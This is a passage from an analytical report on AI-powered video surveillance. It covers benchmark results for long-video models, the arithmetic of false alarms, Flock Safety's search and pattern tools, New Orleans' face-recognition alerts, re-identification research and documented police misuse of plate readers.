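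MM-Lifelong is the only one of the three that extends over days. Its longest part, a set of livestreams, spans 51 days but covers less than 9% of that time. Its week of first-person video is more complete, at over seven hours a day, but the camera follows one person everywhere, whereas a camera at a gate records thousands of people for a few seconds each. Its nearly continuous day of video comes from a video game. StreamArena and VideoOdyssey test models on hours of video. VideoOdyssey includes some surveillance video, but its longest recording of any type is a little over four hours.

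None of these benchmarks tests models on several days of footage from a fixed camera. The CHIRLA office recordings extend over seven months, but they test only whether a system can match people. Claims about searching weeks of footage therefore rest on short clips from fixed cameras and long recordings from other sources. Combining these results could understate accuracy, because a fixed background makes change easier to detect, or overstate it, because weeks of nearly identical mornings make days easier to confuse.

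### Waiting for something to happen

*StreamArena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a standing alert. Of its 3,646 questions on 243 YouTube videos, 774 require the system to watch for a future event and report it when it happens. An alert counts only if its content is right and the frame that triggered it falls between half a second before the event and two seconds after.

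The StreamMind system divides its work among several software processes. One handles the conversation with the user. Each request to watch for something gets its own monitor, which runs until the condition is met. Another process records events, people, objects and key frames in a memory, and others search that memory or the web when a question needs it. A monitor can therefore keep running while the system answers a difficult question about the past.

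StreamMind gave a correct alert in 11.6% of cases, compared with 7.5% for the next best system and 91.5% for people. Its success rate fell from 16.6% when the event came within 30 seconds to 7.5% when the wait was longer than four minutes, while people's fell from 94.6% to 83.4%. The time limit makes these figures lower than they would be in a control room, where an alert ten seconds late is usually still useful. Four minutes is very short compared with a night shift, so the decline over time is more worrying than the low average.

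On questions about the past, StreamMind scored 34.9%. The same underlying model scored 41.5% when it processed up to 128 frames from the video so far only after receiving each question. StreamMind was faster, averaging 27.5 seconds per answer across all the questions that users asked directly, compared with 81.4 seconds. It scored only 17.1% when the evidence was more than half an hour old. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such systems need to get better at choosing what to keep, and that capacity isn't the problem. People scored 63.4% on past events when they could not rewatch the video and 80.7% when they could, which is a good reason to keep the original recording available for checking.

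### One false alarm a minute

Suppose a city checks 1,000 cameras once a minute for a person lying on the ground, and each check covers the whole of the preceding minute. That makes

1,000 cameras × 60 minutes × 24 hours = 1,440,000 checks a day.

Almost all of these checks cover a minute in which nobody is lying on the ground. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the system produces about 1,440 false alarms a day, or one a minute. The share of alerts that are true also depends on how often the event happens:

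share of true alerts = n × r / (n × r + (N − n) × f)

Here N is the number of checks, n is the number that cover a real event, r is the share of real events the system recognises, and f is the false positive rate. The table sets r to 87.5%, the figure for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and assumes each event falls within one check.

| Real events a day | True alerts at f = 0.1% | True alerts at f = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
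| 1 | 0.06% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 5.7% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 98% |

The same software could therefore be useful for spotting cars in a bus lane but nearly useless for spotting guns. With one real event a day, staff would have to review about 1,650 alerts to find each true one, even though the system is right in 99.9% of its checks.

The system may still be worth using. At 30 seconds each, 1,440 false alarms a day take 12 hours of staff time, far less than watching 1,000 screens, and a city might accept that extra work to reach people who have collapsed. It would not be worthwhile if every alert sent an armed officer. Staff may also dismiss a real emergency after a thousand false alarms in a row.

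A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is a reasonable guess for ordinary footage. In the VESSI test, a small model wrongly flagged about 0.07% of frames from videos without any crime, which would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day here. But it missed three quarters of the frames that showed the target activity. The 24% rate from VANTAGE-Bench would produce about 340,000 false alarms a day, though that test used descriptions chosen to be plausible.

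Benchmarks of this size are too small to establish a very low false positive rate. If a model made no mistakes on 59 items, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent items without an error. An operator with 1,000 cameras can collect that many in three minutes, though a fair sample would need to include different hours, seasons and weather. False alarms are simple to count during a trial, but missed events are much harder to measure because somebody has to find them by other means.

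The average rate also does not show where the errors occur. If the model mistook a bench for a person once a minute on a single camera, it would produce 1,440 false alarms a day, and staff could fix that by moving the camera or muting the alert. They could not fix the same number of false alarms this way if they were scattered over 1,000 cameras.

A second model can check each alert before anyone sees it. If it rejects 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the true ones, 144 false alarms remain. With ten real events a day, the share of alerts that are true rises from 0.6% to about 5%. The benefit will be smaller if both models make the same mistakes. Models can also be inconsistent. MIT EECS's *Study: AI could lead to inconsistent outcomes in home surveillance* describes 2024 research in which models often disagreed about whether to call the police over the same video. Some models recommended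 a call when the video showed no crime, and a model might flag one car break-in but not a similar one.

Each additional alert adds errors. On these cameras, 20 alerts, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, would produce 28,800 false alarms a day. The number of staff available to check alarms limits how many alerts are useful long before the hardware does.

The same arithmetic applies to searching for a person. If the station has 50,000 passengers a day and the system wrongly matches 0.1% of them to the man who left the bag, it will flag about 50 wrong people a day and at most one right one. If he stays away for a month, it will produce about 1,500 alerts, all false.

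## Who uses these systems, and for what?

Police in the United States already search video by description, although the tests above covered much less than several days of footage from a fixed camera. Companies also sell the technology to hospitals, shops and households. But some of the functions that worry critics most are still being tested, and the only evidence for others is advertising.

### Flock's search by description

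The Atlanta company Flock Safety built its business on license plate readers, which take still pictures of passing vehicles. Fortune (2026) reports that thousands of law enforcement agencies in 49 states can search its data and share it with each other. The network has around 120,000 plate readers and cameras, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*.

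FreeForm is Flock's free-text search. The product page, Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm*, gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" and "dark SUV with rear bumper damage" as example searches, and states that the tool works without facial recognition. Officers can search for vehicles in both video and plate-reader pictures, but for people only in video. The small print of *FlockOne*, Flock Safety's page for a bundle of its products, includes the same limit.

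Flock Safety (2025) announced that FreeForm also worked with video from other companies' systems, so a city doesn't need Flock's own video cameras to use it. Police can also search cameras that businesses, campuses and other agencies choose to share. The company said a free software update would soon let every existing plate reader record video, but it did not make clear whether officers could then search those cameras for people. If they could, the distinction between plate readers and video cameras would lose most of its practical importance.

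Officers use FreeForm to look for people. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports at least hundreds of such searches, including "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras, and some mentioned the person's race or signs of their politics. Such loose descriptions fit many people, so their usefulness depends heavily on how narrowly the officer limits the time and place.

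Flock's Condor video cameras can also follow a person who is in view. For 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*, a reporter walked in front of two cameras in Bakersfield, California, while watching the live feed. *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras*, by the security expert Schneier, quotes a passage about a man rollerblading down a bike path in Georgia. One camera zoomed in and tracked him as he passed, and minutes later he appeared on another camera further along. The people watching the feeds noticed the second sighting, so the episode doesn't show that Flock's software linked the two.

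### What WIRED found in the code

Much of what the public knows about Flock's newer functions comes from two reconstructions by the magazine WIRED, in August and September 2026. For the August article, Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron worked from files exposed through Flock's login pages, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* reports that they and an independent researcher known as Buchodi built a mock-up of a tool called OS Investigate without access to the live version. For the September article, WIRED reconstructed part of Flock's search interface from code that officers' browsers receive.

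This is good evidence of what an officer can type and click, but a mock-up can't show how accurate the results are or how often anyone asks for them. The OS Investigate files also didn't include the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers.

The September reconstruction includes an "AI-powered watch list", a standing alert for a chosen part of a city. An officer marks out the area, and the system monitors the video cameras there until it detects someone who fits a description, such as "person wearing scrubs". Alerts for people require full video cameras. Flock was already advertising alerts for a "person in orange vest" in 2025, so the main addition seems to be that an officer can cover a whole area more easily. Near a hospital, the scrubs alert would match staff at every shift change.

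Vehicle alerts can run on plate readers alone. 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* describes a demonstration in which the presenter asked for an alert whenever a car with multi-coloured wheels passed any of five plate readers. The software only has to check pictures of passing cars, which is far less work than analysing a continuous stream.

OS Investigate, which Flock first called Nightshift, is a pattern search tool with 69 ready-made prompts that officers can edit. Of the prompts WIRED examined, 19 concern patterns, and 14 need no plate, name or physical description. The officer supplies a place, a period and a behaviour, and the tool returns vehicles or people that match. One prompt lists the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over the past 14 days, to find possible witnesses. Another finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days.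 A third identifies people with more than two arrests in two years, maps their homes and requests a detailed "workup" on three of them.

The tool can combine vehicle sightings with police case files, arrest records, 911 logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. It can then link a number plate to names, addresses, relatives and phone numbers. It filters out buses, large lorries, trailers and company vans, which leaves mostly private cars.

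A license plate makes a vehicle much easier to follow than a pedestrian. The plate stays the same from day to day, so the software avoids most of the re-identification errors that arise when people change clothes. The meaning of a vehicle's pattern of visits is much less certain. Suppose plate readers around a shopping district record 20,000 private cars in three days, and 5% of them visit at least three shops. A search for that pattern returns 1,000 cars. If ten of them belong to shoplifters, 99% belong to other people, even if the software has read every plate correctly.

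Such a list can still help an investigator who has other evidence to narrow it, such as a witness's report of a grey hatchback. Chad Marlow, an ACLU attorney, told WIRED that the danger was officers fishing for crimes, and that a prompt's wording can shape the results. Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, sees great value in the general approach. *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*, a critical account in Current Affairs, quotes him describing "pattern of life" surveillance as a very important way to find terrorists and other criminals.

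Flock did not dispute the features WIRED described. A spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, said that OS Investigate was in development with a small group of police partners, was separate from the plate-reader product, and might change before any wider release. Flock has long said that its cameras can't identify or follow individual people. That may be true of a plate reader alone, but a police force that also has OS Investigate can put a name to a plate after the camera has recorded it.

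Simpler pattern searches are already on sale. FlockOne includes a plate-reader upgrade that, according to Flock, can "uncover accomplice vehicles".

| Flock function | Kind of use | Does it need video? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeForm search for vehicles | Free-text search | No | In use |
| FreeForm search for people | Free-text search | Yes | In use |
| Alerts for described vehicles | Standing alert | No | On sale |
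| Watch list for people in a marked area | Standing alert | Yes | In the interface, extent of use unknown |
| Search for accomplice vehicles | Pattern search | No | On sale |
| OS Investigate | Pattern search | Not for the vehicle prompts | In testing |

### Real-time crime centers

Hundreds of US police departments have a real-time crime center, and many now run on AI software, according to NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026). A leading product, Fusus, from the public-safety company Axon, combines data from body cameras, dashcams, 911 dispatch, gunshot detectors, plate readers, city cameras and the cameras of businesses that opt in. Just over 100 agencies had Fusus in 2024, and Axon says the number has more than doubled since.

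Police value these systems mainly for saving time. Benjamin Weir, a captain in Oklahoma City, told NPR that analysts could work with 40 different systems but that this would slow them down. Quincy Whitner, a lieutenant in Greenville County, South Carolina, said Fusus combined city footage with license plate data, which helped his department find a man who had shot a police officer and fled. In both accounts, the benefit comes from having the data in one place. Neither officer describes searching for a person by typing a description, so their accounts are better evidence for combining databases than for vision-language search.

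Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told NPR that the public debate about Flock puzzled him because crime centers have plate readers and much more, including drones, video analytics and the ability to go back through past footage. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice pointed out that police once had to follow a person or sit through a stakeout. Weir and Whitner are glad to save that time, but she regards the effort as a protection because it discouraged police from watching people without good reason.

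Some planned uses go beyond looking for a particular person. In April 2025 Michael Kemper, security chief of New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority, said that someone "acting out, irrational" could trigger an alert to security or police. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025) reports that officials were exploring this. It resembles the request to report anyone "behaving suspiciously" that troubled Stanley, since alerts would depend on what the model classifies as irrational.

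### New Orleans

New Orleans was the first American city known to have a live face-recognition network. It is run by Project NOLA, a private non-profit that the former police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009, which collects video from more than 5,000 cameras on private property. According to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), about 200 of these cameras compare the faces of passers-by with "hot lists" of about 250 people. The network uses biometric identification and doesn't search by description, but it is a standing alert in daily use, so its history gives some idea of how a city might handle other kinds of alert.

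The Marshall Project reported that police officers who had downloaded Project NOLA's app received a notification and a location when a camera detected someone on a wanted list. The technology played a part in dozens of arrests from 2023 onwards. Police also used it after the New Year's attack that killed 14 people in 2025 and after ten people escaped from the city jail that May. A 2022 ordinance had limited police face recognition to specific violent crimes and required trained examiners to oversee it, but the council wrote those rules for searches by the police, and these alerts came from a non-profit.

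The system produces hundreds of hits on busy days, compared with dozens of arrests over about two years. This difference is not an error rate, because one person can set off several cameras and the lists include people whom Lagarde suspects of serious crimes but no agency has asked him to find.

In April 2025, shortly before The Washington Post revealed the alerts, police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused them because they might have violated the ordinance. She still wanted them, and Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports that she told a council committee her department had seen the benefit of immediate alerts. That September, the council put off its decision on expanding facial recognition, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

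By December 2025 a proposed ordinance to formalise the arrangement had failed to advance. A plan for a city-run system had also stalled because of fears that the state or federal government would take it over for uses such as immigration enforcement. Although the automatic alerts had been paused, Project NOLA was still running searches for state and federal police and sending "unsolicited" tips to the New Orleans police department.

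More recent decisions concern other technology. In August 2026 the council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). A month later the city became the latest to refuse a $300 million federal grant program for high-tech policing, according to Ludwig's *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police* (2026).

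### Shops, hospitals and homes

Private owners supply many of the cameras that police search. An older ACLU white paper quotes Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, as saying that apartment complexes, hotels, malls and hospitals might pay for a camera but that usually only the police look at it. Flock now wants the owners to search as well, and offers FreeForm to shops and corporate security teams. Flock Safety's *How AI Video Search Helps Healthcare Security Teams Respond Faster* (2026) promotes it to hospitals, where guards may know only what someone was wearing or which way they went. The need is plausible, but the page is marketing and doesn't show how many hospitals have bought the product.

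Some businesses welcome the cameras. Tim Blake, who owns a bar in the French Quarter of New Orleans, has a Project NOLA face-recognition camera over his door and another inside that can spot hidden guns. He told NPR that he and his staff feel safer and that people tend to behave when someone is watching. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) reports that face and voice scans have appeared at businesses and residences in New York City. NVIDIA's documentation includes a safety-vest alert as a workplace example, but that doesn't show that any employer uses the software this way.

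Home cameras are getting similar functions, as Plumerai's search software shows. Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, announced a partnership that would have let police agencies using Flock ask nearby residents for doorbell footage, but not watch their cameras live. Sacra's *Flock-Ring Partnership Enables Doorbell Requests*, an analysis for investors, describes how Flock would have benefited, so the plan apparently did not go ahead.

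### Outside the United States

The British police searches of custody photographs described above happen after the event and don't require continuous video analysis. In November, Hipolito (2026) reported in *Police Want AI Surveillance, But What About Your Privacy?* that police in Belize plan to have AI analyse CCTV footage so that more officers can stay on the streets.

In a commentary on New Orleans that argues against live face recognition, the ACLU says in passing that the technology is active in China and Russia. It does not say whether police in either country can search video by description. The Chinese case deserves much closer study.

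### Do police solve more crimes?

Individual cases are a good argument for these tools. Fortune reports that police credit Flock with helping to find missing people and suspects in violent crimes. On Flock's website, an operator at the Elk Grove police department describes sometimes looking through 6,000 hits for one car, whereas FreeForm can bring up three cars with a click. At two seconds a picture, 6,000 hits take more than three hours to check, which is a long delay if a child is missing. In another testimonial published by Flock, Major Patrick Krieg of the Dunwoody police recalls tracking vehicles across the city and having teams in place before the suspects got out.

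The time savings are plausible because search is good at narrowing down a large archive. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) describes a related Flock product that returns a few dozen relevant images in seconds. But companies choose which customers to quote, and they are unlikely to choose one whose search returned the wrong cars. The Elk Grove and Dunwoody stories are also about vehicles, so they are not evidence that searches for people work.

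Other police forces are still trying the technology out. In New Jersey, police in Cape May County used AI to look for clues in the decades-old disappearance of an 11-year-old boy, and Trenton has a growing network of AI cameras that track pedestrians and drivers. *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations and proof* (News From The States, 2026) covers both, and its title suggests that some people are not yet convinced.

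Crime figures are harder to interpret than individual cases. *New Orleans AI surveillance cameras*, an article in the student newspaper The Tulane Hullabaloo, reports Project NOLA's claim that its cameras cut gun violence by 80% in "one extremely high-crime area". Project NOLA was assessing its own work, and gun violence in such an area would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, since very bad years tend to be followed by more typical ones.

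Murders in New Orleans as a whole fell by 39% in 2024, compared with 23% nationally, so the city had about a fifth fewer murders than if it had followed the national trend. The cameras might explain some of the difference, but so might ordinary policing, social programs or chance.

Omojola and Crawford (2026), in *New Orleans is safer*, credit violence prevention programs for the fall in violent crime. Like Lagarde, they are arguing for a cause, since they want the city to keep funding those programs. The city's reductions in violent crime were still historic when they wrote, a year and a half after Kirkpatrick paused the alerts. This suggests that instant alerts to officers were not essential, but the pause did not fully test this because Project NOLA kept sending tips.

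Older figures mostly measure activity. The city's own crime center handled 3,110 cases in 2018 and 8,174 in 2020, according to The Lens' *The Toolbox*, and in February 2021 it was monitoring 975 live feeds. These numbers predate vision-language search. The rise in cases handled could mean that the center was solving more crimes or only that officers were asking for its help more often.

None of these figures separates the effect of vision-language search from that of the cameras and plate readers police already had. A trial could measure this effect by giving investigators FreeForm for a random half of suitable cases and comparing clearance rates, the share of crimes police count as solved. It would have to be large. If police normally clear 14% of burglaries, for example, reliably detecting a rise to 16% would take about 5,000 burglaries in each half. For missing people, the time taken to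 find them would be a better measure. Researchers would also need to count the innocent people whom officers stopped or investigated because of a search, since the tool could raise both that number and the clearance rate.

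## What can days of searchable video reveal, and what harm is documented?

A week of video from one street shows thousands of people, hardly any of whom matter to an investigation. Critics argue that when this footage is searchable, many harmless sightings can together reveal someone's religion, illness or relationships. They also argue that people lose the protection of going unnoticed, and may avoid protests or friends as a result. Another of their concerns is that a search can turn someone nobody had suspected into a suspect. Support for these arguments varies widely, and most of the documented abuse so far involves license plate readers, not video.

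### A week on one street

A hypothetical camera overlooks a street with a bus stop, a mosque, a dialysis clinic and a block of flats. A woman leaves the flats at 07:50 each weekday and catches a bus. On Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday she enters the clinic at about 14:00 and comes out four hours later. On Friday she goes into the mosque shortly before midday prayers. A man leaves the flats with her only on Wednesday and Sunday mornings.

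A neighbour might notice any one of these things and forget it by the evening. Together, they suggest where she lives, what she believes, that her kidneys are failing and that she is seeing someone. This is the aggregation argument, but the footage supports only guesses. She might work at the clinic, or keep her father company during his treatment. Even so, an employer who wrongly concludes that she is seriously ill can do her as much damage as one who is right, and she may never learn why. A vision-language model could add guesses based on her appearance. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025), a study of everyday personal videos, lists health, religion, sexual orientation and political leanings among the attributes at risk.

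Software alone would struggle to reconstruct the woman's week. On DeepChange, the outdoor test set described above, the top match was right 54.5% of the time. At that rate, a system linking Monday's sighting to one on each of the other six days would get about three of the six links right. If the errors were independent, it would get all six right only about 3% of the time. A person checking the clips could correct many of the mistakes, and would also know which front door to watch. Someone interested in this particular woman could therefore reconstruct her week, but an automatic diary of everyone on the street would contain many errors.

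The same footage can also work in reverse. Suppose the operator has linked everyone's sightings correctly and replaced names with numbers, and a colleague wants to know which number is hers. If people pass the camera 4,000 times a day, spread evenly over 16 hours, the number in any five minutes is

4,000 ÷ (16 × 12) ≈ 21.

The colleague knows that she caught the 07:50 bus on Monday, which leaves about 20 other candidates. If a third of them keep to the same timetable, knowing that she caught it again on Tuesday still leaves about seven. But the colleague also saw her in the street at 14:00 on Thursday. Someone who passes twice a day at random times has about a 1% chance of being there in that five-minute window, so the expected number of other people who fit all three sightings is 0.07. The unusual Thursday sighting does the most to identify her, and the colleague can then follow the rest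 of her week in the footage.

### How few sightings single someone out

Researchers have measured this effect in whole populations, mostly with phone records. Their measure, unicity, is the share of people whose record is the only one that contains a given number of points (each a place and a time) drawn at random from it. In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each accurate only to the hour and the nearest phone mast, singled out 95% of the people in their data. Making the data coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution. At that rate, data ten times as coarse would still leave about four fifths as many people unique.

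Other researchers objected that this result was an artefact of small datasets. One estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a population of 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested the objection in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using three months of phone records from a million people. Two points singled out 69% of them, three points 93% and four points 98%. The critic's method, applied to a sample of 200,000 of the same people, predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, less than half the true figure.

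For a population of 60 million, the researchers used a model to estimate that four points would single out 93% of people. They could prove only a lower bound of 22%, which rose to 87% with five points. Bigger crowds therefore do hide people better, but by less than the objection assumes.

Roadside cameras are a closer comparison than phones. Gao, Sun and Cai (2019), in *Quantifying privacy vulnerability of individual mobility traces*, used a month of plate readings from 516 fixed sites in Guangzhou. Five sightings singled out about 90% of vehicles, even when the time of each was known only to the half day. But that figure comes from a sample of 100,000 vehicles out of 14 million. They found that the number of vehicles matching a single sighting grew in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a car that was unique in the sample might match several others in the whole city. Consecutive sightings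 also identified cars less well than scattered ones, because each added little new information to the one before.

Identifying someone from a unique set of location points also requires knowing that person's points. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025), two points singled out about 97% of 100,000 people in Japan, while one point singled out 13%. Yet *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey of the field, describes a comparison of seven real methods in which the best re-identified only 20%, partly because two records of the same person often differ in places and times. An earlier attempt to find 172 drivers' homes from two months of their movements got 9 right.

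This gap offers some protection when a city publishes traffic data without names, but much less against a police force or camera owner, who still has the pictures and can look at the face or license plate.

### "An officer could have seen it"

All of this happened in a public street, where the woman chose to walk past her neighbours. An officer at the bus stop could lawfully have watched her enter the clinic and written it down. Tau and Burke (2025) note in an Associated Press investigation, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, that US courts have generally upheld the collection of licence plate data on public roads. On this view, people in public have no secrecy to lose, and a camera only saves the police the work of following them.

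That argument is good for a single sighting but much weaker for a whole week. If a man with a gun crossed the street ten minutes ago, finding him on camera reveals little that a witness would not have reported. But watching one spot around the clock takes more than four full-time officers, so replacing Flock's roughly 120,000 cameras would take about 500,000. In practice, the officer who could have seen the woman would never have been there. Someone would also have had to pick her out in advance, whereas a recording lets the police choose whom to follow afterward. She loses what Stanley describes as practical obscurity, in which people could see her but nobody could easily put the sightings together.

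A case in Georgia shows how much it matters that searchable cameras reduce the effort of watching someone. According to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), Marci Bakely's former boyfriend, the police chief of a small town 15 miles away, looked up her plate and her teenage daughter's in Flock about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. He kept texting Bakely about where she had been. She put up cameras to see whether he was outside and asked a mechanic three times to look for a tracker on her car. State agents arrested him for stalking and misuse of the system, and he died before a trial. Following her in person that often would have been nearly impossible, and she might have noticed him.

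The scale of surveillance doesn't explain what is wrong with an officer looking once, for a bad reason. Prosecutors in Wisconsin have charged an officer who allegedly checked whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic (he has pleaded not guilty). The alleged purpose is objectionable however few sightings were involved. Following someone for a week may also be justified, for example if the person is a suspected kidnapper. NOTUS's *D.C. Won’t Say How It’s Using Its Flock Cameras* repeats Flock's claim that the company's license plate readers have helped locate more than 10,000 missing people since 2025. Scale also gives no obvious point at which a few sightings become too many, a problem for courts that the next section discusses.

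### Searches of video

The best evidence that police search video for people is the hundreds of searches that 404 Media reported on in July 2026. Officers searched for tattoos and particular sports shirts and, in some cases, for race or signs of a person's politics. Race or a slogan on a shirt can be a legitimate part of a witness's description, but the same search terms could also be used to find anyone of that race or opinion. The logs record what officers typed but not whom police then stopped, so they are stronger evidence of a serious opportunity for abuse than of actual harm.

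They may also be a small part of what officers do with the tool. Have I Been Flocked's *Data update* (2026), from a website that collects search logs and is critical of the company, covers 1,900 free-text searches of cameras in Dunwoody, Georgia, all of which described vehicles. One town's log is weak evidence about the whole country, but the site had no motive to play down searches for people. The log gave no reasons for the searches, so nobody outside the police could tell which were proper.

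The clearest documented harm from video came from unsecured cameras and involved no search. 404 Media found in December 2025 that Flock had left at least 60 of its Condor cameras, the model that follows people, exposed on the internet. Anyone could watch live, download 30 days of recordings or change the settings without a password. The feeds showed unattended children at a playground, and one was sharp enough to show that a man stopped on a bike path was watching rollerblading videos on his phone. Benn Jordan, the technologist who discovered the exposure, said he had used the footage and public sources to identify specific people.

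OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025) classes the episode as an incident in which harm occurred, rather than a hazard, and says the company's response does not change this. That seems fair with regard to privacy, though the reporting does not show that a stranger used the feeds to hurt anyone. The 30-day archive made the mistake considerably worse, because anyone who found it could have looked for one child's routine over a month, whereas a live feed exposes only whoever is there at the time.

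More people may see footage than its subjects expect, even when no one misuses it. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* describes training material that Flock accidentally exposed. The material was for workers in the Philippines who review and label images of people and vehicles in the United States. Companies commonly train image software this way, and the material does not show that any worker misused an image.

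### Searches of license plates

Plate readers have many more documented victims. The Washington Post's analysis of police and court records found at least 50 law enforcement officers whom authorities had accused of misusing the readers or charged with doing so. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases. In 26, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners, or women they wanted to meet.

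Flock told the newspaper that such officers are a small share of its 140,000 active users, and David Ulevitch, a partner at one of its investors, called the number "infinitesimally small". Forty-six out of 140,000 is about one in 3,000, but that counts only officers whose misuse came to light. Ulevitch added that Flock's records were the reason these officers got caught, which is true of some of them. In April 2026 Flock introduced an optional feature that looks for suspicious searches, and about one agency in four had switched it on. After it flagged signs of misconduct in Albany, Georgia, the police department there fired five officers.

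The Institute for Justice's longer list, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), supports the suspicion that more checking finds more cases. It had 197 entries, many of them from that summer and a good number resulting from audits. Prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, have charged one officer who allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches on a former girlfriend and her acquaintances. The total should be read with some care because the institute is a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers, and because it counts each of the five Albany officers separately and includes officers who looked up themselves or their own cars. The true rate of misuse is unknown, and one in 3,000 is better read as a minimum.

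A few of the entries concern honest mistakes. In Brookfield, Wisconsin, officers with guns drawn stopped an innocent person because of an alert for a vehicle that did not belong in the system. In Auburn, Washington, police used Flock to track down a shooting suspect and arrested the wrong man. Flock says that police flag nine in every million vehicle alerts as inaccurate, a figure that Security Management, a trade magazine, could not verify. Even if the figure is right, a correctly read plate can still lead armed officers to the wrong person when the list it is checked against is wrong.

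Other searches are controversial because of what the police were looking for. Biddle (2026), in *Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People*, obtained logs from Plano, Illinois, that record more than 1,200 searches by agencies under the heading "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations". Many were for particular plates, but some were for people on foot. Police in Norcross, Georgia, more than 600 miles away, ran one search across 6,098 camera networks. Most of the entries had no case number. Because the heading combines three offences, the logs don't show how many searches were for someone who was merely standing about, and a few may have concerned something more serious. Flock did not respond to Biddle's questions.

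Police have also run plate searches for schools and immigration enforcement. In Buford, Georgia, school police ran more than 375 searches in 15 months to check whether families lived in the district, which was over half of all their searches, according to EFF, a digital rights group. A spokesperson said the district was highly sought after and had continuing problems with residency fraud. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* counted more than 4,000 lookups that local and state police had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus, although Flock had no contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

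Cities do not always know who is searching their camera systems. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) describes another Californian city where a setting that took effect without notice let more than 250 agencies run about 600,000 searches the city had not authorised. Most may have been ordinary police work, but the city's police chief lost confidence in the vendor and shut down all 30 cameras.

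The most disputed search took place in Texas in 2025, when the Johnson County Sheriff's Office searched more than 80,000 cameras for a woman who had ended a pregnancy with pills. The officer who ran the search wrote that he feared the man who reported her might have hurt her, and that he wanted to make sure she and her children were safe. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has said her family feared for her life.

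404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* disputes Langley's version. The police reports mention no worried family, only the partner who had called the police, whom the outlet describes as abusive. They also record a discussion of whether the woman could be charged, and the district attorney's office said she could not. A Flock spokesperson cited that answer in the company's defence, while the sheriff's office declined to give more details. The officer may well have been sincere while his colleagues considered prosecuting her. On either account, one man's phone call led to a nationwide search for a woman who had committed no crime, and the search revealed that she had been in Dallas.

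### Suspicion from a pattern

In all these cases somebody already had a person, a car or a description in mind, but a pattern search starts without one. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, objects that this changes the purpose of the cameras from investigating suspicion to generating it. He cites a Flock alert for suspect vehicles seen in several states and a "convoy" search for cars that often travel together. He questions whether any pattern of movement can identify criminals without also flagging far more innocent people. He also expects software trained on past arrests to treat living in a heavily policed neighbourhood as suspicious. These predictions are reasonable, but Stanley does not name anyone harmed by the Flock functions.

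The US Border Patrol's use of plate readers has led to documented harm. Its software flags vehicles by where they came from, where they went and which route they took, and agents may then ask local police to find a reason to stop the driver. Tau and Burke describe Alek Schott, who drove from Houston to a town near the Mexican border, stayed overnight and went to a business meeting with a colleague. Deputies held him by the road for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. Police arrested another driver who was carrying thousands of dollars in cash for a delivery firm whose customers often pay that way. Prosecutors never charged him, but his employer estimates spending $20,000 on legal fees.

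A former official compared the software to the hunches that agents used to form in the field. An agent's hunches can be just as wrong, but they cover only the cars on one road. Because the program monitors millions of drivers, even a small share of wrong guesses affects many people.

It is unclear how often the program is wrong. The deputy who found nothing in Schott's car remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers take to mean that most searches find nothing. One former agent claimed to have found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for, and another former official knew of no seizure based on plate patterns alone. None of these is a measured rate. Customs and Border Protection, the parent agency, said that strict policies and the Constitution govern the program, but declined to describe how it works, citing national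 security.

The same thing could happen to pedestrians, but this is still a prediction. Flock's OS Investigate is in testing. A pattern search for people on foot would be subject to re-identification errors, which could protect people by breaking up their records or harm them by attributing one person's visits to another.

### Do people stay away?

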